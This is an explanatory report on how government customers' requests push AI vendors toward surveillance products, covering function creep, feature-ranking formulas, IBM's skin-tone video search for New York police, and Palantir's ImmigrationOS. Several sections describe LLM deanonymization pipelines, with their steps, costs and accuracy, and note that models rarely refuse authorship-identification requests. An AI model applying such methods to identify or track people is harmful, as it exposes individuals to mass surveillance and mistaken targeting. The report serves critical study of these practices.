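# How Customer Requests Turn General-Purpose AI Toward Surveillance, and What Vendor Review Could Catch

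## What counts as a surveillance use, and what function creep means

Companies adapt the artificial intelligence they sell to their customers' requests, and when the customer is a police force, a ministry or an intelligence agency, the changes often make it easier to watch people. An early example is IBM's image recognition, which its researchers first intended for self-driving cars and pictures on the internet. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, funding and customer interest moved to security, a former IBM researcher told Type Investigations (2018). By 2012 IBM was using footage from New York police cameras to develop searches for people by hair colour, facial hair and skin tone, and in 2013 it released some of these searches in a commercial product.

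A vendor is a company that builds and sells an AI model, cloud service or product, as IBM did here. A deployer is the customer who uses it, in this case the New York Police Department, which says it declined the skin-tone search. General-purpose AI is a model or service for many tasks, such as a language model, which reads and writes text, or an image recogniser, which labels what a picture contains. A customer makes a feature request by asking the vendor to change what a product does, permits, connects to or can handle, whether in a clause of a tender or in a passing remark to a sales engineer.

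### Targeted surveillance, mass surveillance and fraud checks

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), a study of research papers and patents, uses "surveillance" to include some capacity to control or steer behaviour, as well as watching people. It notes that institutions usually introduce surveillance technology as a matter of convenience, efficiency or safety, so a product's name is poor evidence of what it does to people.

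Targeted surveillance is the monitoring of particular people whom an authority has chosen in advance, on grounds it can state. Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of data on a whole population, most of whom nobody suspects of anything. Both can use the same software. An investigator with a warrant can have it transcribe one suspect's calls, and an agency can have it transcribe every call in a province and look for suspects in the text. The definition should also include the capacity to act on individuals, because a census covers a whole population but its tables don't let anyone single out a person.

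The words "or analysis" matter because an agency that buys a dataset has not collected it. In Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center traces an American dispute over mass surveillance to this distinction. Pentagon officials hold that law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans, but they don't count records bought from commercial sellers. The government also excludes foreign intelligence programmes, although these sweep up Americans' communications without a warrant. Patel would treat the gathering and analysis of vast quantities of people's information as mass surveillance, however the agency obtained it. Her test is also better for vendors, because a vendor can see what its product does with a million records much more easily than it can see which legal route the agency used to get them.

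Fraud checks are harder to separate from surveillance because they use the same techniques. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, reproduces a passage from Mark Andrejevic's book *Infoglut* in which McCue, a specialist in data mining, says that methods for scoring credit risk, uncovering fraud and predicting which customers will change phone company also serve the fight against terrorism. The question being asked and the use made of the answer are therefore better guides to what counts as surveillance than the statistical method. A bank that scores a card payment is assessing a transaction the customer brought to it, and it applies the score to that transaction. Once the bank, or an agency with access to its files, uses the scores to follow the customer's movements or to pick out people for unrelated scrutiny, the same model has become part of a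 surveillance system. Some cases will be borderline, such as a welfare office that checks a claimant's address against phone records, and a vendor will usually have to ask about them.

### Four parts of what a product can be used for

Splitting a product's possible uses into four parts is useful because a request can change any one part without changing the others.

| Part | What it covers | A request that would change it |
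|---|---|---|
| What the model is able to do | The tasks it performs well enough for someone to rely on | Add search by clothing to a video tool |
| What the vendor permits | The usage policy and the model's refusals | Stop the model declining questions about named people |
| What data is connected | The files, cameras and databases the product can read | Let it read the vehicle register |
| How much it can process | Storage, speed, number of users and price per item | Raise the limit from a thousand recordings a day to a million |

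A usage policy is the vendor's written rules on what customers may not do. A refusal is when a model declines a request because of its training or the filters around it. What a policy prohibits and what a model refuses often differ. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) listed AI2, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the developers whose policies barred certain kinds of surveillance. The wording varied a good deal. Google prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent, which would cover a spyware company, while AI2 singled out military surveillance, which would cover a defence contractor. Neither rule changes how the product behaves unless the vendor also trains the model to decline, builds a filter or looks at what customers are doing.

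A deployer can use a system for a given purpose only if all four parts allow it, so the most restrictive part sets the limit. Suppose a transcription service handles forty languages, its policy does not mention wiretaps, and a ministry has connected it to an archive of recorded calls, but the service accepts only one file at a time, uploaded by hand. Nobody will run mass surveillance that way. A request for bulk upload would look like a small convenience, but granting it would make mass surveillance possible, because the other three parts already allow it. The danger of a request therefore depends on what the other parts already allow, which a reviewer cannot learn from the text of the request.

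The model's ability can also move with no request at all, simply because the vendor replaces the model with a better one.

### Why people say "creep" and not "innovation"

Writers on technology have long used the phrase "function creep" for systems that take on new purposes. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but none had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

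In this definition, the proper activity is what the system is supposed to do, which people settle by agreement and cannot work out by inspecting the machinery. A transformative change is a change of kind, as when a road camera that counted cars starts to read number plates. Counting twice as many cars would only be a change of degree. "Imperceptibly" means that nobody notices the moment when the change happens, and it is "therewith" contestable because the people who might have objected never got the chance.

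New functions are normal, though, and people usually welcome them. Koops asked why some of them are called "creep", a word that, according to the extract in The Living Library, suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness. His answer, in the abstract carried by The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, is that the concern is partly the change itself and partly that those responsible do not sufficiently acknowledge it as transformative and so as something to discuss. On this account, if a parliament debates whether to open a medical register to the police and then votes to do it, that is not function creep, even if the decision is terrible. Someone who calls a change function creep is claiming that it looks like a continuation but is transformative, and is asking for the debate that nobody held.

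*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz's guest essay for the AI Now Institute's AI Lexicon, describes a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and that an employer later uses to track attendance or check for face masks. Kornweitz argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of such systems, and calls function creep their "modus operandi". The usual view, that the later uses are exceptions which better design or tighter rules could prevent, suggests that somebody had the system under control to begin with.

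He supports this with a legal argument and an example. European data protection law already contains a purpose limitation principle, under which organisations may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not process it further in ways incompatible with them. But it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the principle. His example is the World Food Programme, which registers aid recipients' biometric data in a database called SCOPE with help from local partners. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics and defence firm, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would punish them as suppliers of data to American agencies. According to the Programme, Palantir had no access to the personal data. People were in danger because of what the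 system might now be used for, even though its function had not changed.

Kornweitz is right about general-purpose AI, and I think Koops's definition cannot accommodate the point as it stands. The definition requires a departure from a system's proper activity, and a language model sold for any task has none. A particular deployment does have one. A ministry that buys the model to summarise letters from the public has told its suppliers, its staff and perhaps its parliament what the model is for. If it later has the model sort the letter writers by political opinion, that fits Koops's definition. If these systems are normally repurposed, that is a reason to check on them routinely, which is close to what Koops recommends.

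This report therefore uses "function creep" in Koops's sense, to mean the gradual extension of a system already in use to purposes beyond the one for which people set it up and accepted it. Capability drift is the corresponding change on the vendor's side, the cumulative change in what a product can be used for that results from many separately approved changes. It can go far before any deployer does anything new, and the Syrian case shows that a possible use already has effects. Koops's word "imperceptibly" also fits capability drift poorly, since every change may appear in the release notes with a manager's approval, even though no one examines their combined effect.

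Outside research gives some support for keeping the two apart. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of state and county systems, found drift mainly in what a tool does, how people can appeal, and how the rules get written into law. At New York's labor department, officials extended a tool to another programme, the Excluded Workers Fund, which is function creep in the ordinary sense. But appeal procedures also got worse while the mandate stayed the same, and someone checking only for new purposes would have missed that. The study attributes the pattern to a ratchet effect, in which changes are harder to reverse than to make. Because it examines drift inside public offices rather than in a vendor's product, it supports having a second term more than it supports this particular one.

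### What language and vision models add

Older surveillance software could search only for features that someone had chosen in advance. The system that New York's police tried out tagged stills from video with physical details, such as the colour of a person's clothing, and officers could search by those tags.

Current models loosen this constraint at several points. Speech recognition turns recordings into text, translation puts the text into a language the analyst reads, and summaries reduce how much the analyst has to read. Plain-language search lets someone look for "a man who seems to be waiting for someone near the east gate" without an engineer first creating a category for it. None of these functions is specific to surveillance. Offices also buy them to handle meeting minutes and foreign correspondence, so a vendor can learn little about how a general-purpose product will be used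 from the sale alone.

The least familiar addition is the linking of records about one person. Earlier platforms joined datasets that shared an identifier, such as a name or telephone number. Just Security gives the example of FALCON-SA, a Palantir tool that the US immigration agency ICE used to link government and commercial databases. A language model can match records by the content and style of a person's writing, even when they share no identifier.

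Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well this works on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked their LinkedIn page in their public profile, so the researchers knew who they were. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and personal links, then an AI agent with web search tried to identify the person from the result. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

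In a further experiment, they built a matching pipeline. A model extracts telling features from each person's posts, a similarity search finds likely matches among the known profiles, and a reasoning model compares the best candidates and gives a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the system makes no guess. With the threshold set so that 99% of guesses were right, the pipeline linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. An adaptation of the classical method, which compares structured data, linked 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning step, since the pipeline linked only 4.4% without it.

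The test somewhat overstates how well the method works, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. On a harder task, linking the same person's accounts across Reddit's film communities, the share at 99% precision was only 2.8%. Still, the price matters more than the exact success rate. At the rates of the agent experiment, a run over 100,000 accounts would cost between $100,000 and $400,000 and name about 67,000 people correctly and some 7,400 wrongly. Accounts outside the test would yield fewer correct names. The wrong names would also belong to real people, and the output would not mark them as wrong.

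More recent models can sometimes identify an author without searching the web. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and a plain instruction to name its author, with no internet access, list of candidates or writing samples. One test set was 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, which had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

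The model can identify an author only if it encountered them in its training data. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, 20% of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by unknown authors. The threat is therefore much greater for people who write a lot in public, such as journalists, academics and prolific forum users, than for someone who posts twice a year. Desai and colleagues also found that models rarely refuse such requests and that deleting old posts doesn't affect models already trained on them. Of the four parts, an ordinary subscription provides the ability and refusals are mostly absent, so the remaining limits are data and volume.

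### Commercially bought data

Data is the easier of the two to get, at least in the United States. Data brokers, companies that gather and resell personal records, hold thousands of details about people's finances, health and habits, according to The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026). Government agencies are among the buyers. Just Security recounts press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military paid for an internet traffic database that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Gizmodo cites a 404 Media report on the Department of Homeland Security's purchases of location data derived from mobile phone ads.

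The Supreme Court held in 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history, and in June 2026 it extended the reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies interpret these rulings as applying only when the government compels a company to hand over data, so they buy location data without a warrant. A bill to stop this passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

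Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of the argument that AI changes what such purchases mean. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He was not a neutral party, since he was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted his company to accept "any lawful use" of its models. But the argument can be checked without relying on him. It is that the records were always for sale, but people were protected by the labour needed to make sense of them, which models remove.

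One can object that the labour had largely gone already. Well before language models, intelligence agencies were combining purchased data in single platforms and could reconstruct a person's routines and contacts from it, as Patel grants. Much commercial data also comes with an advertising identifier or a home address attached, and an ordinary database join is enough to link those records. *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which protesters are identified through purchased datasets. Its central step is also a link of this older kind, possible because someone once connected a TikTok account to a shop for a discount.

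The objection is fair for linking data, but less so for reading it and asking questions about it. Earlier tools required analysts to categorise information before analysing it, while a language model can read reports, transcripts and posts as they are. An analyst can also search by trait instead of by name. Patel's examples include asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE or organise an anti-abortion rally. To answer, the system has to assess everybody in the dataset, so such a question is mass surveillance even if the analyst only looks at ten names.

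The nearest experiment on commercial data, *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025), had Gemini 2.0 Flash infer private facts about 891 Australian volunteers from more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown them. The model had no access to anything the volunteers wrote or clicked. It inferred party preference, employment status and education better than guesses based on census figures, and matched or beat human judges at 1/223 of the cost. The advertisements from a single browsing session were often enough for useful inferences. Gemini 2.0 Flash is far behind what vendors sell in late 2026, so the result probably understates what a buyer could do now. However, none of these three experiments used a broker's files, so the claim about purchased records is an extrapolation from posts and advertisements.

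Patel cites a study in which five language models overestimated their probability of being right by 20 to 60%, and she worries that analysts will fear blame for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a false one. By contrast, Desai and colleagues found that on authorship, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more. A model can evidently be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another, so an agency would have to check how well confidence matches accuracy for each use before relying on the scores. People the agency wrongly puts on a watchlist have little means of finding out.

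Federal law sets few limits on any of this. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly rule out the analysis of purchased data either. OpenAI has said the agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. Both can be true under the Pentagon's definition of surveillance.

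## How a customer's request becomes a product feature

A government agency can ask for a new feature by publishing a tender, a document that describes what it wants to buy and invites companies to bid, or by mentioning the idea to a vendor's engineers. Either way, several people must approve the change, and most of them see only the part of the request that concerns their own job.

### The steps, and who decides at each

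The table gives the usual route. Some requests skip a step or take the steps in a different order.

| Step | Who decides | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tender or informal request | The agency's managers choose what to ask for, and the vendor's sales staff choose whether to respond | The agency knows why it wants the feature, and the vendor knows what the agency tells it |
| Pilot | A manager at the agency, often with a small budget, and the vendor's account manager | Whether the tool works on a small scale |
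| Joint engineering | Engineers on both sides, from day to day | The data, the screens and the habits of the users |
| Testing on the customer's data | The customer, within whatever the contract allows | The vendor sees the records but may not know how the customer got them |
| Contract modification | The agency's contracting officer and the vendor's executives | How the new work differs from the existing contract |
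| Release to all buyers | The vendor's product managers | Demand and cost across all customers, but little of what the next buyer will do |

When ICE wanted a new version of Investigative Case Management, the system in which its investigators keep their files, it held an industry day in June 2023 and asked companies for information in July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone*. It received more than fifty responses but concluded that only Palantir could meet its needs, because Palantir promised a working system in ten months and ICE estimated that competitors would take 18 to 24. The requirements included support for at least 5,000 simultaneous users, mobile and offline use, and storage for videos and scanned documents, a list that an engineer who didn't know the customer could mistake for a description of office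 software.

Agencies sometimes get outside help in writing their requests. In February 2026, ICE was looking for contractors to help define which capabilities it lacked, and Biometric Update pointed out that whoever frames the problem influences which capabilities look urgent. ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, also funds tools that don't exist yet. *New Report Highlights Growing Partnership Between Surveillance Tech and ICE* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) describes a billion-dollar research incubator through which the department helps create surveillance technology.

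Pilots are attractive because a small contract is easy to approve. Fortune (2025) reported that in late October 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles citizenship applications and work permits, began paying Palantir for "Phase 0" of a platform to vet "wedding-based schemes". The name implies later phases, but the official who approves Phase 0 has only a small trial to assess. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies were also for prototypes. A successful pilot shows that the tool helps the people who use it, but the people it is used on take no part in the assessment, so their complaints can't count against it.

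During the pilot or soon after, the vendor's engineers start working with the customer's staff, as Microsoft's did with Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit. The engineers probably know more about how the tool is really used than anyone at the vendor's head office, but their job is to make it work, and the customer may have bound them to secrecy. They also need realistic data, and the customer's own footage has the bad light and odd camera angles that software for recognising people has to handle.

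If the pilot goes well, the simplest way to pay for the full version is to modify an existing contract, since no competitor gets to bid. Officials then decide only whether the new work can go under the old contract, which has already settled whether the agency should buy this kind of system from this vendor.

Vendors often release a feature built for one customer to other buyers for ordinary business reasons. Maintaining a special version costs money, and other customers may pay for the feature if it is in the standard product. By the time the vendor considers this, the product manager sees a finished feature with a satisfied user, and the circumstances of the original request may be several years in the past.

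### How product teams rank requests

Vendors receive far more requests than they can build, and many use a score to put them in order. One of the most popular, according to Atlassian, which makes project management software, is RICE. Sean McBride, a product manager at the software company Intercom, set it out in Intercom's *RICE* (2018):

score = reach × impact × confidence ÷ effort

Reach is the number of people or events the change will affect in a given period, such as customers per quarter. Impact is how much the change will contribute to the team's goal for each of them, on a fixed scale from 0.25 (minimal) through 1 (medium) to 3 (massive). Confidence is how well the evidence supports the estimates, with 100% as high, 80% as medium and 50% as low. Effort is the work required in person-months, where one person-month is what one team member can do in a month. The result estimates the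 total impact per person-month of work.

Suppose that a company selling video software has two requests on its list. The figures are illustrative and come from no real vendor.

| Request | Reach (users per quarter) | Impact | Confidence | Effort (person-months) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the controls usable with a screen reader | 2,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 400 |
| Search footage for a person by description, wanted by one agency | 300 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 450 |

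The team builds the person search first. Nobody has behaved badly, and the arithmetic is right, but the 300 people in the calculation are the agency's officers. The calculation doesn't count the people they will search for, so the score would be 450 whether the cameras filmed a thousand passers-by or a million.

Adding the missing people to the current formula would make things worse. The lowest value on the impact scale is 0.25, so a team cannot record that a feature harms someone. If a team counted a million passers-by as reached by the feature, with an impact of 3, the score would rise from 450 to about 1.5 million.

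The agency's help before the ranking also affected the score. Without the pilot it ran, the team might have put its confidence at 80%, and the person search would have scored 360 and lost. Without the test footage the agency supplied, the work might have taken three person-months, and the score would have been 300. A customer that helps with development therefore moves its request up the list, without anyone at the vendor deciding to favour it.

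McBride didn't present RICE as a complete way to make decisions. He wrote that a team might do a lower-scoring project first, for instance because certain customers won't buy the product without it. A large government contract would fit that exception. Tempo's *RICE score* adds that he built the method to compare ideas against a single conversion goal, the share of customers who take some step such as signing up, and that it works best when ideas share such a measure. A defender could also fairly say that a ranking tool isn't meant to judge ethics, and that lawyers or a privacy team do this separately. That works only if someone sends them the feature, and a score of 450 wouldn't prompt anyone to do so.

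### IBM and the New York police

IBM's work with the New York Police Department went through nearly all of these steps. Most of what the public knows about it comes from confidential IBM documents and interviews that Type Investigations obtained.

IBM's researchers originally had other uses in mind for their object recognition technology, but after the September 11 attacks several of them saw that it suited counter-terrorism. The first large project was in Chicago, where the police let IBM experiment with cameras downtown from about 2005 until 2013. Rick Kjeldsen, a researcher who worked on the New York project from roughly 2009 to 2013, said IBM saw Chicago as a development partner. New York was a paying customer and had the expectations of one.

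IBM joined the New York project in 2007 as a subcontractor to Vexcel, a Microsoft subsidiary, in work worth $60.7 million over six years. The police and Microsoft were building the Domain Awareness System, which brought cameras, number-plate readers and radiation detectors in lower and midtown Manhattan into one dashboard. IBM formally reported to Vexcel, but its researchers also met directly with police staff.

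The police began integrating IBM's software in March 2010. One early use was detecting a bag left in one place for five minutes, so that an operator could rewind the video and see who had left it. In 2011 a police official showed the television programme *60 Minutes* how the software picked out people in red shirts, but she did not mention IBM.

By 2012 IBM was testing new searches by age, gender, hair colour, facial hair and skin tone on close-up images of New Yorkers in the street and at subway turnstiles. Kjeldsen said the researchers took police video to the laboratory both to fix problems with the installation and to try out new technology, so IBM used the same footage for customer support and product development. The police confirmed that they had provided video to make sure the product would work in a crowded city, and pointed out that their agreement with IBM did not prohibit this.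 IBM gave the department licences to run the software on 512 cameras, and the police say they tested it on fewer than fifty.

IBM put some of the new searches into a product in 2013. The police phased the software out in 2016. In 2016 or early 2017, IBM offered them an upgraded version that could search by ethnicity, and the department says it rejected the product for that reason. IBM still released it in 2017 as Intelligent Video Analytics 2.0, which could tag people filmed by body cameras with labels such as "Asian", "Black" and "White".

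The campus police at California State University, Northridge, were among the buyers. Their chief, Anne Glavin, said that IXP, the technology firm that helped sell her the product, had cited IBM's work for New York. New York had adopted the tool to fight terrorism. The Northridge officers have searched by clothing, hair colour and skin tone, and these searches helped detectives find two suspects in a sexual assault case. Glavin also said the cameras stood where they might capture threats such as car robberies or student protests, including along a route to the main administration building, where people go to voice their concerns.

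The police and Kjeldsen disagree about where the skin-tone search came from. Police spokesman Peter Donald said vendors offered tools that could search by race or skin tone, and the department explicitly declined them. When a test version included the feature, he said, officers were told to leave it alone and test others, such as searches by clothing and eyeglasses, to avoid even the appearance of racial profiling. Kjeldsen called the claim that the department had simply tested and rejected these searches misleading. He said IBM would not have explored the feature if the police had said they didn't want it, because no company spends money where there is no customer interest.

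Both accounts could be true. An agency can want to search for people by description and review the work in progress without ever asking for skin tone in particular, and a researcher would reasonably take that as interest. The documents refer to meetings at which police staff and IBM researchers reviewed the development of the body searches at the turnstile cameras, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the department merely received a finished product and turned part of it down. But Type Investigations reported no document in which the police asked for skin-tone search, and Kjeldsen's statement about what IBM would otherwise have done can't be tested.

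The undisputed facts matter more here. The police supplied the footage, and by the summer of 2012 some counter-terrorism officers had a test version that included skin-tone search. The department's refusal to use that search at most kept it out of New York's operations, and IBM went on to develop and sell this kind of search to others. Kjeldsen's general rule is also weaker, at least if the customer he had in mind was New York, because in 2017 IBM released ethnicity tags that New York had just rejected. He had left the project by then and may not have known who wanted them.

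Some of the engineers had seen the problem early. Kjeldsen said he and a few colleagues kept discussing what might happen if the software got better. But they could not say publicly which cameras they used or what they were adding to them, because the police wanted to control public awareness of the scheme. They knew more than almost anyone about where the work was heading and had no evident way to raise their concerns outside the project.

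IBM announced on 23 April 2019 that it was withdrawing the product "from marketing" without a replacement. The trade website IPVM suggested that the reasons were poor sales and press coverage of human rights concerns. The coverage included a second Type Investigations report, which revealed that IBM had sold the software in 2012 to Davao City in the Philippines, where Human Rights Watch had already found evidence that local law enforcement appeared complicit in death squads. IBM didn't answer questions about whether it had checked the city's human rights record before the sale, and it has not explained the withdrawal. If press coverage did cause the withdrawal, it worked slowly, since the product had been released six years earlier, in 2013.

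### Palantir's ImmigrationOS

ICE used a contract modification in April 2025 to order the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS, from Palantir. The system was for Enforcement and Removal Operations, the division that arrests and deports people. A separate division, Homeland Security Investigations, works on crimes such as drug smuggling and trafficking. During Donald Trump's first presidency, Palantir said it would not work directly with the deportation division, citing the risk of human rights violations, according to *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

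The limit Palantir set was never clear-cut. AFSC (2026), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against such contracts, says ICE used Palantir's case management system in those years to arrest hundreds of relatives who came forward to ask about children who had crossed the border alone. Still, Palantir's refusal was the kind of limit a usage policy sets, and the company removed it in 2025.

ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), the official notice of the order, lists three functions. They are to streamline the selection and arrest of people according to ICE's priorities, especially members of criminal organisations, violent criminals and people who have overstayed visas; to track in "near real-time" who leaves the country voluntarily; and to manage each case from identification to removal. The procurement records described in 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions* used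 blunter language, including "complete target analysis of known populations". ICE made the award on 11 April and published the notice on 17 April, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

| Date | Contract action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Order to maintain and enhance Investigative Case Management | Up to $95.9 million |
| 11 April 2025 | Modification of that order for an ImmigrationOS prototype | About $30 million |
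| 25 September 2025 | Second ImmigrationOS modification, for renewal and support | $29.9 million |
| February 2026 | Agreement under which the whole department can buy Palantir software | Ceiling of $1 billion over five years |
| 5 May 2026 | One-year order for the deportation division's case management system | $86.3 million |

The $30 million in most news reports is correct, but it paid only for the first five and a half months, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. A later OrangeSlices notice lists the September renewal at $29,898,236, which brings the total to about $60 million. This is consistent with the contract database HigherGov's page on the 2022 order, *GS35F0086U-70CTD022FR0000170*, which lists a potential value of $159.4 million, up $63.5 million, or 66%. The two ImmigrationOS modifications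 would account for nearly all of that increase.

The same page still describes the order as maintenance and "custom enhancements" for Investigative Case Management. It lists the order as the result of full and open competition, in which Palantir was the only bidder. A reader of the page would see the price go up, but would need the separate notices to learn that the money had paid for a deportation system and that no other company could bid for it.

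Most of ICE's reasons for choosing Palantir without competition, as reported by OrangeSlices, were about saving effort. Investigators already used Palantir's commercial software, which was taking in data from ICE, the wider department and outside sources. It also had its security approval, which alone can take several months. Each of these advantages came from an earlier purchase for a different division. Together they made the new system quick to build, which moves a request up a product team's list, and they are a good example of capability drift. There is also a reasonable case for buying software that already works. *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026) reports that ICE's investigators spent more than $150 million on their own analytics platform, RAVEn, before an inspector general found that agents in six of eleven field offices had largely stopped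 using it.

Palantir's managers recognised that this was a different kind of work. In a message to staff, which 404 Media obtained and the Inquirer quotes, the company wrote that it would be supporting work "substantially distinct from our historical scope" for the deportation division, and explained that the national conversation about immigration had shifted. It called the project a "prototype" and said that longer-term work was still to be decided. ICE had asked for the prototype before 25 September 2025, and it awarded the renewal on that same day. The renewal notice already describes ImmigrationOS as an "existing" system that is being deployed. If anyone separately discussed whether to continue after the trial, they had very little time to do so.

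At least one government strategist at Palantir resigned over the expansion, and 13 former employees accused the company's leaders of complicity in "normalizing authoritarianism". Alex Karp, the chief executive, says he has looked closely at how customers use the products in the United States and will continue to. But in a July 2025 letter to Amnesty International, Palantir wrote that it was "not an oversight authority" entrusted with questioning the executive branch. Outsiders can't judge how much the company checks, because neither ICE nor Palantir will disclose how many people the system tracks, which agencies supply its data or what protects people from mistaken identity. Palantir does say it doesn't track US citizens related to undocumented immigrants.

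In 2026 the contracts became larger and less specific. ICE had paid or committed $150.7 million under the old order by April, and the order ended on 4 May, according to Voidly (2026), a site that republishes federal spending data. The next day a new one-year order began, worth $86.3 million, for the deportation division's "enforcement case management system". HigherGov's record of that order doesn't name ImmigrationOS or confirm that the order continues the same work, though the dates and the division suggest that it does. HigherGov also shows that ICE placed the order under the department-wide agreement of February 2026, for which Palantir was again the only bidder. That agreement lets other parts of Homeland Security buy Palantir's software without their own tenders, which comes close to releasing it to all buyers within one department. Tang reports a further payment of about $45.8 million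 in June to modernise the investigators' system.

Palantir has meanwhile added an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement) to the case management system. Palantir designed it in September 2025, according to AFSC. The app shows potential deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how reliable their address is. Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that by September 2026 it came as standard on deportation officers' phones. New recruits could open it before they had passed their background checks, and the government had never published the privacy assessment that the law requires. A user guide, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises, indicates that officers may need to turn off the app's normal safeguards during "special operations" against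 predefined groups, an option that someone had to request or think of.

The data going into these systems has grown as well. In August 2026, ICE planned to pay the data broker LexisNexis millions of dollars more for records it can feed into a Palantir platform, according to procurement documents described in Cox's *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (2026). Officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had also improperly given ICE data on millions of people, which ICE passed on to Palantir, according to court filings described in Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). A vendor cannot easily tell from such files that its customer should not have them.

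In October 2026 Wired reported on lawsuit filings alleging that federal agents built files on people observing ICE operations and stored them in Investigative Case Management. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. If it is true, the agents needed no new feature, because a system for keeping files on suspects can also be used to keep files on observers.

The same month, ICE cancelled a planned competition for the system that tracks visa screening and decided to move the system to Foundry, Palantir's data platform. The five-page justification includes no cost, schedule, or evaluation of why ICE chose Palantir. Until now, the software that agencies use to screen visa applicants has supplied data to a Palantir-built system. After the move, it will run inside one.

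## Evidence that government contracts change what AI firms build

IBM used police footage to develop searches for people by skin tone and later sold such searches to others, but a single case can't show what a company would have built without the police as a customer. To study that, researchers need records of everything that many firms released. China keeps such records, and economists have used them in two studies of facial recognition companies.

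### How police footage can end up in a shop

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, start from a simple model of a firm that writes software for two markets. In words, it is:

commercial software depends on: government data, private data, shared tools, commercial staff

government software depends on: government data, private data, shared tools, government staff

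A firm can use the same video for a police system and a shop system, or the same algorithm once it has trained it, but a programmer who spends the week on one system can't spend it on the other. In the paper's example, a company wins a contract with a city police department and trains an algorithm to follow faces from one camera to the next. It then builds on that algorithm to sell shops a product that tracks customers around the store and predicts what they will buy. The firm can also reuse tools such as software for storing and moving large files, which it improves because the police gave it so much data to handle.

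Extra government data can therefore raise commercial output directly, through training, and indirectly, through better tools. It can also lower commercial output if the police work takes staff away from other products, and it adds little if the firm already has private data that is just as good. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these firms, 1,095 had won at least one contract. The researchers counted products using a ministry's records, since Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades. A neural network then sorted the products by intended customer, based on their descriptions. For example, a "visual recognition system for smart retail" counted as commercial. Products with no clear customer counted as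 neither commercial nor government.

The economists compared police contracts with each other, because the police tend to pick firms that are already larger and more productive, which would skew a comparison with firms that had no police contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce if it had bought fewer. They then followed each firm before and after its first police contract.

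Three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2% over the pre-contract level. The standard error is 0.55, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.8 and 2.9. The firms with data-rich contracts had also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%, so the police work had not displaced the commercial work.

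The extra data account for only part of the growth. Firms with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, compared with about 7.7 more for firms with data-rich contracts. By this estimate, roughly a quarter of the 7.7 came from the additional footage. The rest could come from the money, experience or reputation that any police contract brings, and this comparison can't separate them.

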